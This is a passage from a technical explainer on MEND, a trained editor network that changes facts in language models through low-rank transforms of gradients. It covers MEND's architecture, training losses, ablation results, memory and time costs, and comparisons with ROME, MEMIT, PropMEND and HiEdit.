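so the mask also changes $u$ and $\delta$, but only by multiplying each entry by a factor. It could turn $(1, 2, 0)$ into $(5, 0, 0)$. It could not turn it into $(5, 0, 3)$, because any multiple of zero is zero. (The offset $B$ can fill in such entries, but it doesn't depend on the gradient.) MEND can combine any entries of $u$ and $\delta$ into a new entry.

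### From two vectors to a weight change

For each token, MEND joins the two vectors end to end into one vector $z$ with $m + n$ entries, after normalising each entry by its mean and spread over the training edits. It then applies two blocks of the same form:

$$h = z + \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(s_1 \odot (U_1 V_1 z + b_1) + o_1\bigr),$$

$$g = h + \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(s_2 \odot (U_2 V_2 h + b_2) + o_2\bigr).$$

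The function ReLU replaces negative entries with zero and keeps the others. Each matrix $V$ reduces a vector of $m + n$ entries to $r$ entries, and the matching $U$ expands it again. The vectors $b$, $s$ and $o$ are learned biases, scales and offsets. The first $m$ entries of $g$ are the new layer input $\tilde u$, and the other $n$ are the new output gradient $\tilde\delta$. The weight change is then

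$$\Delta W = -\alpha \sum_t \tilde\delta_t\, \tilde u_t^\top.$$

Joining the vectors lets each new vector depend on both original vectors. This helps when two edits give a layer nearly the same input but require different outputs. An editor that transformed $u$ alone would give both edits nearly the same $\tilde u$.

Each block is residual, meaning it adds to its input instead of replacing it. Training starts with the part inside ReLU at zero, so the vectors initially pass through unchanged. The editor therefore begins with something close to the fine-tuning gradient and learns corrections to it.

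The example from before can go through one block by hand. Suppose the layer input averages $(0, 2, 0)$ over the training edits, the output gradient averages zero, and every entry has a spread of 1. Normalising then turns $u = (1, 2, 0)$ into $(1, 0, 0)$ and leaves $\delta$ as it was, so $z = (1, 0, 0, 0.5, -1)$. Let $r = 1$, with

$$V_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}^\top,$$

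all scales equal to 1, and all biases and offsets equal to 0. Then $V_1 z = 1$, and the block adds $(4, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ to give $h = (5, 0, 0, 0.5, -1)$. If the other block adds nothing, the result is $\tilde u = (5, 0, 0)$ and $\tilde\delta = (0.5, -1)$, the pair that restored the edit to full strength. The last entry of $\delta$ has determined how large the first entry of $\tilde u$ becomes.

In this example, normalisation removed the unwanted 2, which a block could not have done. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so both blocks can only raise entries of the normalised vectors or leave them unchanged. Normalisation subtracts each entry's average, which greatly shrinks any entry that is large for nearly every edit, and such an entry carries little information about the particular edit anyway. To weaken other entries, the editor can raise the ones it needs while a smaller step size scales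 everything down. Mitchell and colleagues do not discuss this restriction, but their results suggest it is not severe.

MEND shares one editor network among all edited matrices of the same shape. In a transformer, the feed-forward part of each layer has one matrix that widens the vector and another that narrows it. In distilGPT-2, the vectors have 768 entries between layers and 3,072 inside the feed-forward part. The configuration for this model edits both matrices in the last three layers. These six matrices have only two shapes, so two editor networks are enough. Each matrix has its own scales $s$ and offsets $o$, which let the shared network treat layers somewhat differently. The scales and offsets total 15,360 numbers per matrix, while each shared network has about 29 million weights.

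The step size $\alpha$ is a single learned number for each edited matrix, and it starts at 0.0001. The paper subtracts the product of the new vectors from the weights, as in the formula above, but Mitchell's code adds it. Both versions can produce the same weight changes because the code allows $\alpha$ to become negative during training.

### An exact factoring and a chosen rank

MEND learns how to transform the vectors $u$ and $\delta$. The chain rule already gives both exactly, for every model and every edit, so the decomposition of the gradient doesn't have to be learned. Descriptions of the method sometimes confuse the two steps. *CaseEdit* (Reddy and Kuo, 2025), a data set of edits to everyday knowledge about household objects, describes MEND as "learning a low-rank decomposition of the gradients". The project page for *MEND* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) is easy to misread in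 the same way, because it says the method learns to transform the gradient "using a low-rank decomposition".

The low rank of the editor's own weights is a design choice. Each block could use a full matrix with $(m + n)^2$ weights instead of the product $U V$, which can only represent matrices of rank $r$ or less. Using the product makes the editor smaller but less flexible. Changing $r$ would change the editor's size and perhaps its quality, but not how the gradient is factored.

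This choice also explains an apparent contradiction in the paper. Mitchell and colleagues write that the editor's size is $O(d)$, so it grows linearly with the layer's width $d$. But their table of ablations (tests that remove or change one part of the method) gives the size as $O((m + n)^2)$, which is quadratic in the width. The matrices $U$ and $V$ in a block have $2(m + n)r$ weights in total. This total grows linearly with the width if $r$ stays fixed, and quadratically if $r$ grows with the width or the blocks use full matrices.

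In the official configuration $r$ is 1,920. For distilGPT-2 and BART-base, the two models in the ablations, $m + n$ is $768 + 3{,}072 = 3{,}840$, exactly twice that number. One block then has

$$2 \times 3{,}840 \times 1{,}920 = 14{,}745{,}600 = 3{,}840^2$$

weights, the same as a full matrix. The low-rank form saves nothing at this size, and in narrower models it costs more than a full matrix would. Two networks of two blocks each have 59 million weights in total, which is not small next to the 82 million of distilGPT-2.

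The reduction in weights appears in larger models. GPT-J, a text generator with 6 billion weights, has vectors of 4,096 entries between layers and 16,384 inside the feed-forward part. At the same $r$, a block has 79 million weights, compared with 419 million if it used full matrices. The whole editor has about 315 million, or 5 per cent of the base model's total, compared with about 1.7 billion for an editor with full matrices.

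### Sharing the network and transforming only one vector

Mitchell and colleagues tested several simpler or larger versions of MEND on the continuation task with distilGPT-2 and on zsRE questions with BART-base. One version has a separate network for each matrix. Others transform only the layer input, only the output gradient, or only the shorter of the two for each matrix, and leave the other vector normalised but otherwise unchanged. The weight counts in the table are calculated from the official configuration and the widths of distilGPT-2.

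| Version | Editor weights | distilGPT-2: edit success | distilGPT-2: rise in perplexity | BART-base: edit success | BART-base: fall in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEND | 59 million | 0.86 | 0.225 | >0.99 | 0.001 |
| No sharing | 177 million | 0.86 | 0.195 | >0.99 | 0.001 |
| Only $u$ | 26 million | 0.63 | 0.559 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| Only $\delta$ | 26 million | 0.80 | 0.445 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
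| Only the shorter vector | 5 million | 0.80 | 0.593 | 0.98 | 0.002 |

Sharing networks makes editing only slightly worse. Separate networks triple the editor's size, to more than twice that of distilGPT-2 itself, but edit success stays at 0.86 and perplexity rises only slightly less. Apparently most of what the editor learns about one feed-forward matrix also applies to matrices of the same shape in neighbouring layers, and the scales and offsets adjust for the differences. The edited layers were all close together near the end of the model, so the test doesn't show that layers far apart could share a network equally well.

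The BART results barely distinguish the other versions, which all score at least 0.98. The differences are larger on the continuation task, where transforming only $\delta$ gives an edit success of 0.80, compared with 0.63 for transforming only $u$. The size of the editor can't explain this gap. The two versions have the same number of weights, because $u$ is shorter than $\delta$ for the widening matrix and the lengths are swapped for the narrowing matrix.

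That may seem surprising, since $\tilde u$ determines which inputs the edit affects, but the task may explain it. Its "rewordings" are the same passage with part of the beginning removed, so the edited layers probably receive much the same vectors as before for tokens near the end. Normalised layer inputs may then work well enough without further changes. The output must change differently at each of the ten target tokens, however, and this depends on $\tilde\delta$. Transforming $u$ might matter more on a task with real paraphrases, or with unrelated inputs that closely resemble the edit.

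The version that transforms only the shorter vector is the smallest, with about a twelfth of MEND's weights. It transforms $u$ for the widening matrix and $\delta$ for the narrowing one, both with 768 entries. Mitchell and colleagues take its edit success of 0.80 as a sign that the method could extend to much larger models, in which $m + n$ approaches 100,000 but the shorter vector still has only about 10,000 entries. The result calls for caution, though, because this version raises perplexity by 0.593, more than two and a half times as much as the full editor does, and the test used a model with only 82 million weights.

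### Feed-forward or attention weights

MEND can edit any weight matrix that multiplies a vector, including the query, key, value and output matrices of attention. Mitchell and colleagues chose the feed-forward matrices near the end of the model. The official configurations edit these matrices in the last three layers of BERT and the GPT models, and in the last two layers of both the encoder and the decoder of BART and T5.

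To check the choice of feed-forward weights, Mitchell et al. also trained editors for the attention matrices of the same layers in four large models. On GPT-J, edit success on the continuation task was 0.88 with feed-forward weights and 0.54 with attention weights. Editing attention weights was also less successful in the other three models, although KnowledgeEditor had made its largest changes to attention matrices.

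Mitchell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first draws on Geva and colleagues (2021), who suggest that the later feed-forward layers store concepts people can interpret, which would make these layers a natural place for new facts. The second is that feed-forward matrices hold most of a model's weights, so an editor has more weights to change. In each layer of GPT-J, the feed-forward matrices have 134 million weights and the attention matrices have 67 million.

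The comparison also doesn't control for MEND's use of one network for all matrices of the same shape. All four attention matrices in a GPT-J layer are 4,096 by 4,096, so a single network has to serve all twelve in three layers. Query and key matrices do something quite different from value and output matrices, which determine what information a token takes from the others, yet only the scales and offsets would distinguish the two kinds within the shared network. At $r = 1{,}920$ this network has 63 million weights, a fifth of the combined total for the two feed-forward networks. Testing an attention editor without sharing, or with one network for each kind of matrix, would show how much of the gap between 0.54 and 0.88 comes from the attention weights themselves.

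Later editors still change only feed-forward weights, but fewer of them. MALMEN, a successor to MEND for large batches of edits, changes only the narrowing matrix in each edited layer. *Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same in the last six layers. It still uses hooks to collect the layer input and the output gradient, but it takes the layer input only at the position of the label (the target answer) and solves a least-squares problem to find one weight change for the whole batch.

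## How an editor is trained

A MEND editor can turn $u$ and $\delta$ into many other pairs of vectors, most of which would make a bad edit. Training adjusts the editor's weights to produce good pairs, using up to 500,000 practice edits and measuring how each one affects the base model. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as an inner loop that runs the editor and an outer loop that checks whether the edit worked.

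### One training step

With the prime minister example, a step runs as follows.

1. Draw an edit ("Who is the prime minister of the UK?", "Boris Johnson"), a rewording of it ("Who is the UK PM?") and an unrelated input ("What team does Messi play for?").
2. Run the frozen base model on the unrelated input and store its output probabilities.
3. Run the base model on the edit, compute the fine-tuning loss and its gradient, and keep $u$ and $\delta$ for each token at each matrix to be edited.
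4. Pass these vectors through the editor to get $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$.
5. Apply the resulting weight change to obtain the edited weights.
6. Run the edited model on the rewording and on the unrelated input, and compute a loss for each.
7. Backpropagate the combined loss through the edited weights into the editor, and discard the edited weights.

In the last step, let $G$ be the gradient of the combined loss $L$ with respect to an edited matrix $\tilde W$. For an edit of one token, $\tilde W = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\tilde u^\top$, and the chain rule gives

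$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde\delta} = -\alpha\, G\tilde u, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde u} = -\alpha\, G^\top \tilde\delta, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = -\tilde\delta^\top G\,\tilde u.$$

Ordinary backpropagation carries the first two on to the editor's weights. The editor does not receive the rewording or the unrelated question as input, but both influence what it learns because $G$ depends on them.

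In Mitchell's code, each training step handles one edit and one unrelated input. Every ten steps, the Adam optimiser updates the editor's weights and the step sizes $\alpha$ using the average gradient. Training ends when the loss on 500 validation examples has not fallen for 20,000 steps. Mitchell and colleagues also report their final results on the validation set, so the scores may be slightly too high.

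### The two losses

The loss for edit success and the loss for locality are

$$L_e = -\log p_{\theta_e}(y'_e \mid x'_e), \qquad L_{\mathrm{loc}} = \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{loc}}) \,\|\, p_{\theta_e}(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{loc}})\right),$$

where $x'_e$ is the rewording and $y'_e$ its new answer. Training minimises

$$L = 0.1\, L_e + L_{\mathrm{loc}}.$$

$L_e$ covers only the rewording. No term directly rewards the new answer to the original question, and for zsRE the code even removes the original question from its list of rewordings. Such a term is apparently unnecessary. The editor builds the weight change from the layer inputs of the original question, so a change that works for a rewording will normally work for the original too. The code also records edit accuracy on the rewording alone, which is usually a harder test than the paper's measure of edit success, the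 average over the original question and the rewording.

The weight of 0.1 on the edit term makes training quite cautious. Suppose one edit gives "Boris Johnson" a probability of 20 per cent on the rewording and leaves the Messi question untouched. Its loss is $0.1 \times 1.61 = 0.16$. Another edit raises "Boris Johnson" to 54 per cent, but the model's answer about Messi falls from 90 to 72 per cent, with the lost 18 points going to a single other answer. The two terms are then 0.06 and 0.10, so the total is again 0.16, even though the second edit leaves the desired answer most likely for both questions.

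*A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that MEND's locality loss has no margin, unlike KnowledgeEditor's cap on the divergence. Even a tiny change in the unrelated output therefore adds to the loss. Mitchell and colleagues set the trade-off to 0.1 for every model and task. Later users have chosen other values. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* sets it to 1.0, checks three unrelated inputs per edit, adds a small penalty on the size of the weight change and goes through the practice edits only once.

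### Why training needs no second derivatives

Training an editor means differentiating through a weight change that already contains a gradient. This can require second derivatives, depending on which weights the training adjusts. Take a model with a single weight $\theta$, and let $J$ be the loss after the edit. The editable training of Sinitsin and colleagues adjusts the model itself. With $\theta_e = \theta - \alpha L'(\theta)$, where $L$ is now the fine-tuning loss,

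$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = J'(\theta_e)\,\bigl(1 - \alpha L''(\theta)\bigr).$$

The second derivative appears because moving $\theta$ also changes the gradient that the edit will use. Now freeze $\theta$ and let an editor with one weight $\phi$ scale the gradient, so that $\theta_e = \theta - \phi L'(\theta)$. Then

$$\frac{dJ}{d\phi} = -J'(\theta_e)\, L'(\theta),$$

and $L'(\theta)$ is just a fixed number. The same holds for MEND, since $u$ and $\delta$ depend on the base model and the edit but not on the editor. The hooks in Mitchell's code detach both vectors, which makes the software treat them as constants.

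In a real model, $L''$ has an entry for every pair of weights. Software can avoid writing out this matrix, but it still has to record the edit's backward pass and differentiate through it, and MEND doesn't need that record. Mitchell and colleagues describe two other ways that freezing the base model saves memory. Editable training keeps a second copy of the original model to compare outputs with, whereas MEND can use the frozen model. Editable training also needs gradients for the whole model even if the edit changes only the last layer.

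Because of these savings, MEND could run on the four models of 2.7 to 11 billion weights, where Mitchell and colleagues did not have enough memory for editable training. On a small model, editable training can give better edits. On distilGPT-2, it reached an edit success of 0.93 and raised perplexity by 0.094, compared with 0.86 and 0.225 for MEND. Editable training could adjust every weight of the base model in advance, which MEND by design cannot do.

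### Measuring divergence over several tokens

For a true-or-false verdict, $L_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is easy to compute exactly, because there are only two possible outputs. An answer of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has more than 100 trillion possibilities, and the exact KL divergence is a sum over all of them. It can also be written token by token:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{y_{<i} \sim p_\theta}\; \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, p_{\theta_e}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\right).$$

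Each term compares the two models' predictions for the next token, averaged over the beginnings $y_{<i}$ that the original model might produce. Mitchell and colleagues replace this average with a single beginning, taken from the answer in the data set, and divide by the answer's length:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{approx}} = \frac{1}{|y_{\mathrm{loc}}|} \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{loc}}, y_{\mathrm{loc}}^{<i}) \,\|\, p_{\theta_e}(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{loc}}, y_{\mathrm{loc}}^{<i})\right).$$

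In one zsRE example, the unrelated question is which fictional work Dennis Rickman belongs to, and the answer is "EastEnders". If the tokens are "East" and "Enders", training compares the predictions for the first token, and again after "East". For the continuation task, it compares predictions at every token of an unrelated passage.

The approximation assumes that the answers in the data set resemble those the model would give. If the base model would have answered "Coronation Street", an edit could change what follows "Coronation" without affecting the measured divergence. Only the first token avoids this problem, because nothing comes before it. Mitchell and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that the unrelated inputs come from the model's original training data. They concede that sampling answers from the model would be more principled but take more computation, and they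 cite the low drawdown in most of their tests as evidence that the approximation works. That evidence is fairly weak for question answering, where drawdown doesn't count changes to answers that were already wrong.

The justification also doesn't seem to fit the T5 models, which learned question answering from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Mitchell's instructions describe Natural Questions as the default source for measuring drawdown in this task, but the code uses it only for validation. During training, the code takes the unrelated questions and their answers from zsRE.

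### Practice edits and what they can teach

The practice edits have to come in large numbers, so nearly every part of them is generated automatically or drawn at random.

| Task | New output | Rewording | Unrelated input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER | true or false, with equal odds | the claim translated into another language and back | another claim |
| zsRE | a highly ranked alternative answer from BART-base | mostly the question translated and back | another question |
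| Continuation | ten tokens sampled from distilGPT-2 | the same passage without part of its beginning | another passage |

For zsRE, the code draws both the new answer and the rewording at random from a list each time a question comes up. The new answer for Ursula K. Le Guin's birthplace might be Addis Ababa on one pass through the data and a different city on the next. The editor therefore has to extract the requested answer from the gradient, because memorising an answer for each question would not help. It can still learn how to carry out a type of edit, such as changing a person's birthplace, whether or not the new answer is true.

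The choice of answers still limits the range of edits. The alternatives are already plausible under the base model, so they probably require a smaller change than an answer it ranks far down. This applies most directly to BART, because editors for the T5 models are trained on BART's alternatives rather than T5's own. Similarly, distilGPT-2 generates the targets for the much larger GPT-J. Some FEVER edits have the model's existing verdict as their target, and the editor can learn from these to make little or no change.

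The rewordings used in training limit how well the editor can learn to generalize its edits. Translating a question into another language and back usually preserves its structure, so this method trains the editor to handle new words and word order. The continuation task trains it to handle missing context but includes no paraphrases.

In their conference slides, Mitchell and colleagues define the scope of an edit more broadly than these data can teach. The edit should change the answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" but not the answer to "Who is the UK deputy PM?" Back-translation would hardly ever produce a question like the first, and a random draw would rarely produce one like the second, so the editor is trained on few related questions whose answers should stay the same. The losses also include no questions about the consequences of an edit, a gap that *PropMEND* (2025) addresses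 by changing the training objective. Since every training edit starts from the original weights, the editor never trains on a model that earlier edits have changed.

### Starting from the gradient and normalising it

The entries of $u$ and $\delta$ can differ in size by several orders of magnitude. If $u$'s entries are around 1 and $\delta$'s are around 0.00001, $\delta$ will have little effect on a network that adds them up with similar weights, even though it holds the information about how the output should change. Normalising the entries removes this imbalance. Mitchell's code updates their means and standard deviations token by token during training and then keeps them fixed, so it normalises a user's edit with statistics from the practice edits.

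The editor starts as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, because each block begins with $U = 0$ and a random $V$. Setting both to zero would also give the identity, but training could never move away from it. If $z$ is the block's input and $q$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $UVz$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial U} = q\,(Vz)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial V} = U^\top q\, z^\top.$$

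If $U$ and $V$ both start at zero, their gradients are also zero. If $U$ starts at zero but $V$ is random, $U$ changes at the first update and $V$ can change from the second.

ReLU causes a similar problem because its input is exactly zero at the start of training. Standard software sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0, which would prevent the blocks from learning. Mitchell's code instead uses a function with the same output but a slope of 1 at zero.

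The identity start lets the information in both vectors reach the weight change intact while the editor is still untrained. The first edits still differ from fine-tuning. Normalisation turns an entry of 2 into −2 if the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so some weights may initially move the wrong way. The code also adds the weight change with an initially positive $\alpha$, so the first edits tend to raise the loss. The initial sign of $\alpha$ hardly matters, since Adam's first updates are large enough to reverse it almost at once.

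Mitchell and colleagues tested both measures by leaving out one at a time.

| Version | distilGPT-2: edit success | distilGPT-2: rise in perplexity | BART-base: edit success | BART-base: fall in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEND | 0.86 | 0.225 | >0.99 | 0.001 |
| Without identity start | 0.27 | 0.898 | 0.94 | <0.001 |
| Without normalisation | 0.02 | 0.370 | 0.97 | <0.001 |

On the continuation task with distilGPT-2, edit success falls from 0.86 to 0.27 without identity initialisation and to 0.02 without normalisation. Removing either one also makes training take about ten times as long. The editor without normalisation also raises the model's perplexity more than the full version does.

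The poor starting point may not be the only reason for the 0.27. Mitchell and colleagues say this version replaces the zeros with random values, but in the released code, choosing the random start also removes the connection that adds each block's input to its output. Every entry of $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$ is then the direct output of a ReLU, so neither these entries nor those of their product can be negative. As a result, a single edit cannot raise some weights in a matrix while lowering others. If the published test used this code, some of the loss comes from that restriction.

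On zsRE with BART-base, edit success falls only to 0.94 and 0.97. Differences are hard to detect on this task because ordinary fine-tuning of the same model already reaches 0.96.

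## What it costs to train an editor for each model

A trained editor needs only one forward and one backward pass to make a correction, but someone must first train it for the base model in question. If training takes time $T$ and each edit then takes time $c$, the total time for $n$ edits is

$$T + cn.$$

Fine-tuning has no $T$ and direct methods such as ROME have a small one, but both have a larger $c$ than a trained editor. An editor therefore saves time only if it makes enough edits. Training one also takes memory and requires preparing practice edits.

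### Training time and practice data

Mitchell and colleagues trained every MEND editor on a single graphics card, either an NVIDIA RTX Titan or an A40. They report that training takes less than a day even for models with more than 10 billion weights. They capped training at 500,000 steps and stopped it early if the validation loss was no longer falling. Early stopping probably ended training before the cap for the largest models, because finishing all 500,000 steps in a day would require an average of 0.17 seconds per step, and each step includes four forward and two backward passes through the base model.

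Practice edits mostly take little effort to produce because software generates them, and one set can serve several base models. Some human work is still needed, since according to Mitchell and colleagues, people filtered the false zsRE answers that BART had produced.

An editor meant to also propagate its edits needs fewer training edits but more work on each one. The RippleEdit training set in *PropMEND* has only 3,686 edits, but they come with about 34,000 questions, roughly nine per edit. *PropMEND* also introduces a data set of short invented stories, with 4,000 edits for training. It builds this set from handwritten story templates, uses reference answers from GPT-4.1 and removes facts that a small Llama model didn't know. Removing those facts ties the data to what a particular base model knows, although the paper also uses the same set for a Qwen model.

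### Memory during training

At the usual 32 bits per weight, the 11-billion-weight T5 model takes up 44 of the 48 gigabytes on an A40 GPU. Mitchell and colleagues therefore trained its editor in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that halves the model's size to 22 gigabytes. They could not use bfloat16 for the editable training of Sinitsin and colleagues, which became numerically unstable at 16 bits.

Editable training needs memory for a second copy of the model and for training every weight, which for GPT-J means 6 billion weights. MEND trains only the editor's 315 million. The Adam optimiser stores two running averages for each weight it trains. The figures below are rough estimates of the memory needed for GPT-J, in gigabytes at 32 bits per number.

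| Held in memory | Editable training | MEND |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 24 | 24 |
| Second copy of the base model | 24 | – |
| Edited matrices and their gradients | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Editor | – | 1.3 |
| Gradients of the weights in training | 24 | 1.3 |
| Adam's running averages | 48 | 2.5 |
| Total | 123 | 32 |

MEND's total fits in the memory of one A40 GPU, while editable training would need at least three. Both methods must also store intermediate results from the forward pass for the backward pass. Editable training stores them for the whole model, while MEND can skip the layers below the lowest one it edits.

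Mitchell and colleagues note that they measured their own version of editable training without gradient checkpointing, a technique that discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed. Checkpointing would not reduce any of the amounts in the table. Storing the original model's outputs on disk in advance would remove the need for the second copy but still leave about 99 gigabytes. MEND's memory use also becomes a problem when one training step covers many edits, so MALMEN runs the editor and the base model separately.

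### The size of the editor

*PropMEND* lists as a limitation that the editor is "as large as the edited language model", and attributes this to MEND. But for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion weights, the paper reports one version of the editor with 163 million weights and another with 3.4 billion.

The difference comes from sharing. Each feed-forward part of this model has three matrices, two that widen the vector from 1,536 to 8,960 entries and one that narrows it again. For all three, the layer input and output gradient together have $m + n = 10{,}496$ entries. With the same $r = 1{,}920$ as in MEND, an editor network of two blocks has

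$$4 \times 10{,}496 \times 1{,}920 \approx 80.6 \text{ million}$$

weights. Two shapes require two networks, or 161 million weights, and the separate scales and offsets for each matrix bring the total to 163 million. The larger version gives each of the 42 matrices in 14 layers its own network, and $42 \times 80.6$ million is about 3.4 billion.

| Editor | Base model | Editor weights | Share of base model |
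| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KnowledgeEditor | BERT-base, 110 million | 54 million | 49% |
| MEND | distilGPT-2, 82 million | 59 million | 72% |
| MEND | GPT-J, 6 billion | 315 million | 5% |
| PropMEND, shared networks | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 163 million | 11% |
| PropMEND, separate networks | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 3.4 billion | about 220% |

So the shared editor is smaller than the stated limitation implies, and the separate one is larger, at more than twice the size of the model it edits. An editor this big is mainly a problem during training, when its weights, their gradients and Adam's averages take up 54 gigabytes at 32 bits. That is more than an A40 GPU can hold, even without the base model. The shared editor needs 2.6 gigabytes for the same values.

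The larger editor was much more accurate on familiar kinds of edits but hardly better when both the entities and the relations were new. It was also trained on 30,000 edits instead of 4,000, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from its size.

At a fixed $r$, a shared editor is smaller relative to the base model when the base model is larger. For Llama-3-8B, with vectors of 4,096 and 14,336 entries, the same design would need about 283 million weights, or 3.5 per cent of the number in the base model.

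### Time and memory for each edit

*PropMEND* also compares the memory and time that several methods need on 50 examples with the same Qwen model. Without any editing, the model used 6,763 mebibytes (MiB) of memory and took 61 seconds to answer the test questions. The table shows what each method added. Continued pretraining means training all the model's weights on the text of the new fact, here for four steps.

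| Method | Added memory (MiB) | Added time, 50 examples (s) | Added time per example (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continued pretraining | 25,160 | 1,442 | 29 |
| MEMIT | 4,966 | 1,059 | 21 |
| MEND, 5 layers | 8,747 | 111 | 2.2 |
| PropMEND, 5 layers | 8,741 | 84 | 1.7 |
| PropMEND, 14 layers | 10,217 | 102 | 2.0 |

These times cannot include training the editors. Once trained, both editors were about ten times as fast as MEMIT but added roughly twice as much memory. Continued pretraining took the most time and added the most memory. Much of that memory probably holds gradients and optimiser averages for all 1.5 billion weights, which take up about 18 gigabytes.

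The running times are less informative than the memory figures. On the GH200 processor used for this test, four training steps on a few sentences should take a second or two, so most of the 29 seconds probably went on other work, such as copying or reloading the model. The methods also received different inputs. MEND and MEMIT need a prompt and an answer, so each story became three edits for them, while PropMEND received the whole story as one text.

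The paper concludes that the number of edited layers affects memory and time more than the editor network does. The small size of the shared editor's weights, about 620 MiB, supports this. But on the Qwen model, editing 14 layers instead of 5 increased the added memory by only 17 per cent. The effect was clearer on Llama-3.2-1B, where editing 12 layers instead of 3 doubled the added memory, from 7,542 to 15,163 MiB. Part of the increase may come from how far down the edited layers are, because the backward pass has to run from the output to the lowest of them.

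### How many edits repay the training

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) timed four methods on 10,000 edits to GPT-J. MEND took 98 seconds, not counting the time to train its editor. Fine-tuning took about 29 minutes, MEMIT 7.44 hours and ROME 12.29 hours.

Suppose the MEND editor took a full day, or 86,400 seconds, to train. Its total time equals ROME's when

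$$86{,}400 + 0.0098\,n = 4.42\,n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{86{,}400}{4.42 - 0.0098} \approx 19{,}600.$$

Training the editor saves time over ROME after about 19,600 edits and over MEMIT after about 32,400. These break-even points are proportional to the training time, so an editor that trained in six hours would save time over ROME after about 4,900 edits. The same calculation gives more than 500,000 edits for fine-tuning, but it applies less well because fine-tuning trained on all 10,000 facts together, so its time may not grow in proportion to the number of facts.

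The result also depends heavily on the implementation. Meng and colleagues note that MEMIT spends its time on separate calculations for each fact, which their code runs one after another. Running them in parallel would make MEMIT faster and raise the break-even point. The timings in *PropMEND* give a lower one. MEMIT took 19 seconds longer per example than MEND, so MEND would make up for a day of training after about 4,600 examples.

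MEND's speed matters little at this scale because its edits had almost no effect. Meng and colleagues measured how often GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on CounterFact. It did so for 15.2 per cent of the facts before any edit and for 15.7 per cent after 10,000 edits with MEND. ROME raised the share to 50.2 per cent but seriously damaged facts about related subjects that should have stayed the same. The model preferred the correct answer on 83.5 per cent of prompts about those facts before editing and on 50.2 per cent afterwards. MEMIT succeeded on 98.9 per cent of the edits, and the model still preferred the correct answer on 73.7 per cent of the prompts about related subjects.

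The break-even calculation therefore compares two methods that both fail when all the edits go into one copy of the model. In the same experiments, MEND worked well for a single edit, but its performance had already dropped sharply at six. It could still make 19,600 useful edits in total if users spread them over many copies of the model, with only a few in each, or regularly restored the original weights.

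ROME and MEMIT also require a one-off computation, which the timings above may not include. To avoid disturbing the model's response to common layer inputs, both methods use the average of $uu^\top$ over a large sample of text, where $u$ is the input to the matrix they edit. The MEMIT runs in *PropMEND* used 100,000 samples. In GPT-J, $u$ has 16,384 entries, so the average is a matrix of 268 million numbers for each edited layer, or about a gigabyte. Computing it takes only forward passes and no practice edits. Each hour spent on this computation would lower MEND's break-even point against ROME by about 800 edits.

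Each new base model requires training the editor again. If a company replaced its model every three months, an editor that took a day to train would have to make almost 220 edits a day to save time compared with ROME. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that, in theory, one editor could spread its training time over several base models.

For someone with a single error to fix, the difference between 4.42 seconds and a hundredth of a second is negligible, but a day of training is a long wait, so a simpler method may be enough. Mitchell and colleagues tested a cache that needs no editor training. It stores each edit and returns the new answer whenever the model's internal vector for a question is close enough to the stored one. On zsRE, the cache had an edit success above 0.99, slightly better than MEND's 0.98, with the same drop in accuracy. But it reached only 0.32 on a harder version of zsRE,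 where MEND reached 0.66, and it failed almost completely on the continuation task. Its distance threshold also has to be chosen for each task. On zsRE, halving the threshold lowered edit success to 0.70, and doubling it lowered the model's accuracy on other questions by 22 percentage points.

### Models with 8 or 9 billion weights

The figure of less than a day dates from 2021 and applies to MEND's training procedure. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested trained editors, including MEND, on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Both models are smaller than the largest T5, so a MEND editor for either should still fit on one A40 at 16 bits and train in a similar time if the practice edits and number of steps are comparable.

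HiEdit is more demanding to train. It is trained on long sequences of edits to the same model, and the loss after each edit also covers several earlier ones. A second network selects which layers to change. Training that network involves comparing an edit to the selected layers with an edit to all the layers, so the procedure must evaluate two edited models instead of one.

The extra training produces an editor that can make far more edits to one model. After 8,000 successive zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, HiEdit's success rate on the edited questions was 82 per cent, while MEND's was zero. Wang and colleagues continued to 20,000 edits, about the break-even number for a day of training at the GPT-J speeds. If training took three days, the break-even number would be almost 59,000, well beyond the longest sequence they tested.

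## How well editors handle edits unlike those they were trained on

An editor is trained on a particular mix of questions, answers and rewordings, but its users will want edits outside that mix. Editors do best on new facts of a familiar type. They are less reliable on closely related questions whose answers should stay the same, and weakest on questions about what follows from a new fact.

### New facts of a familiar type

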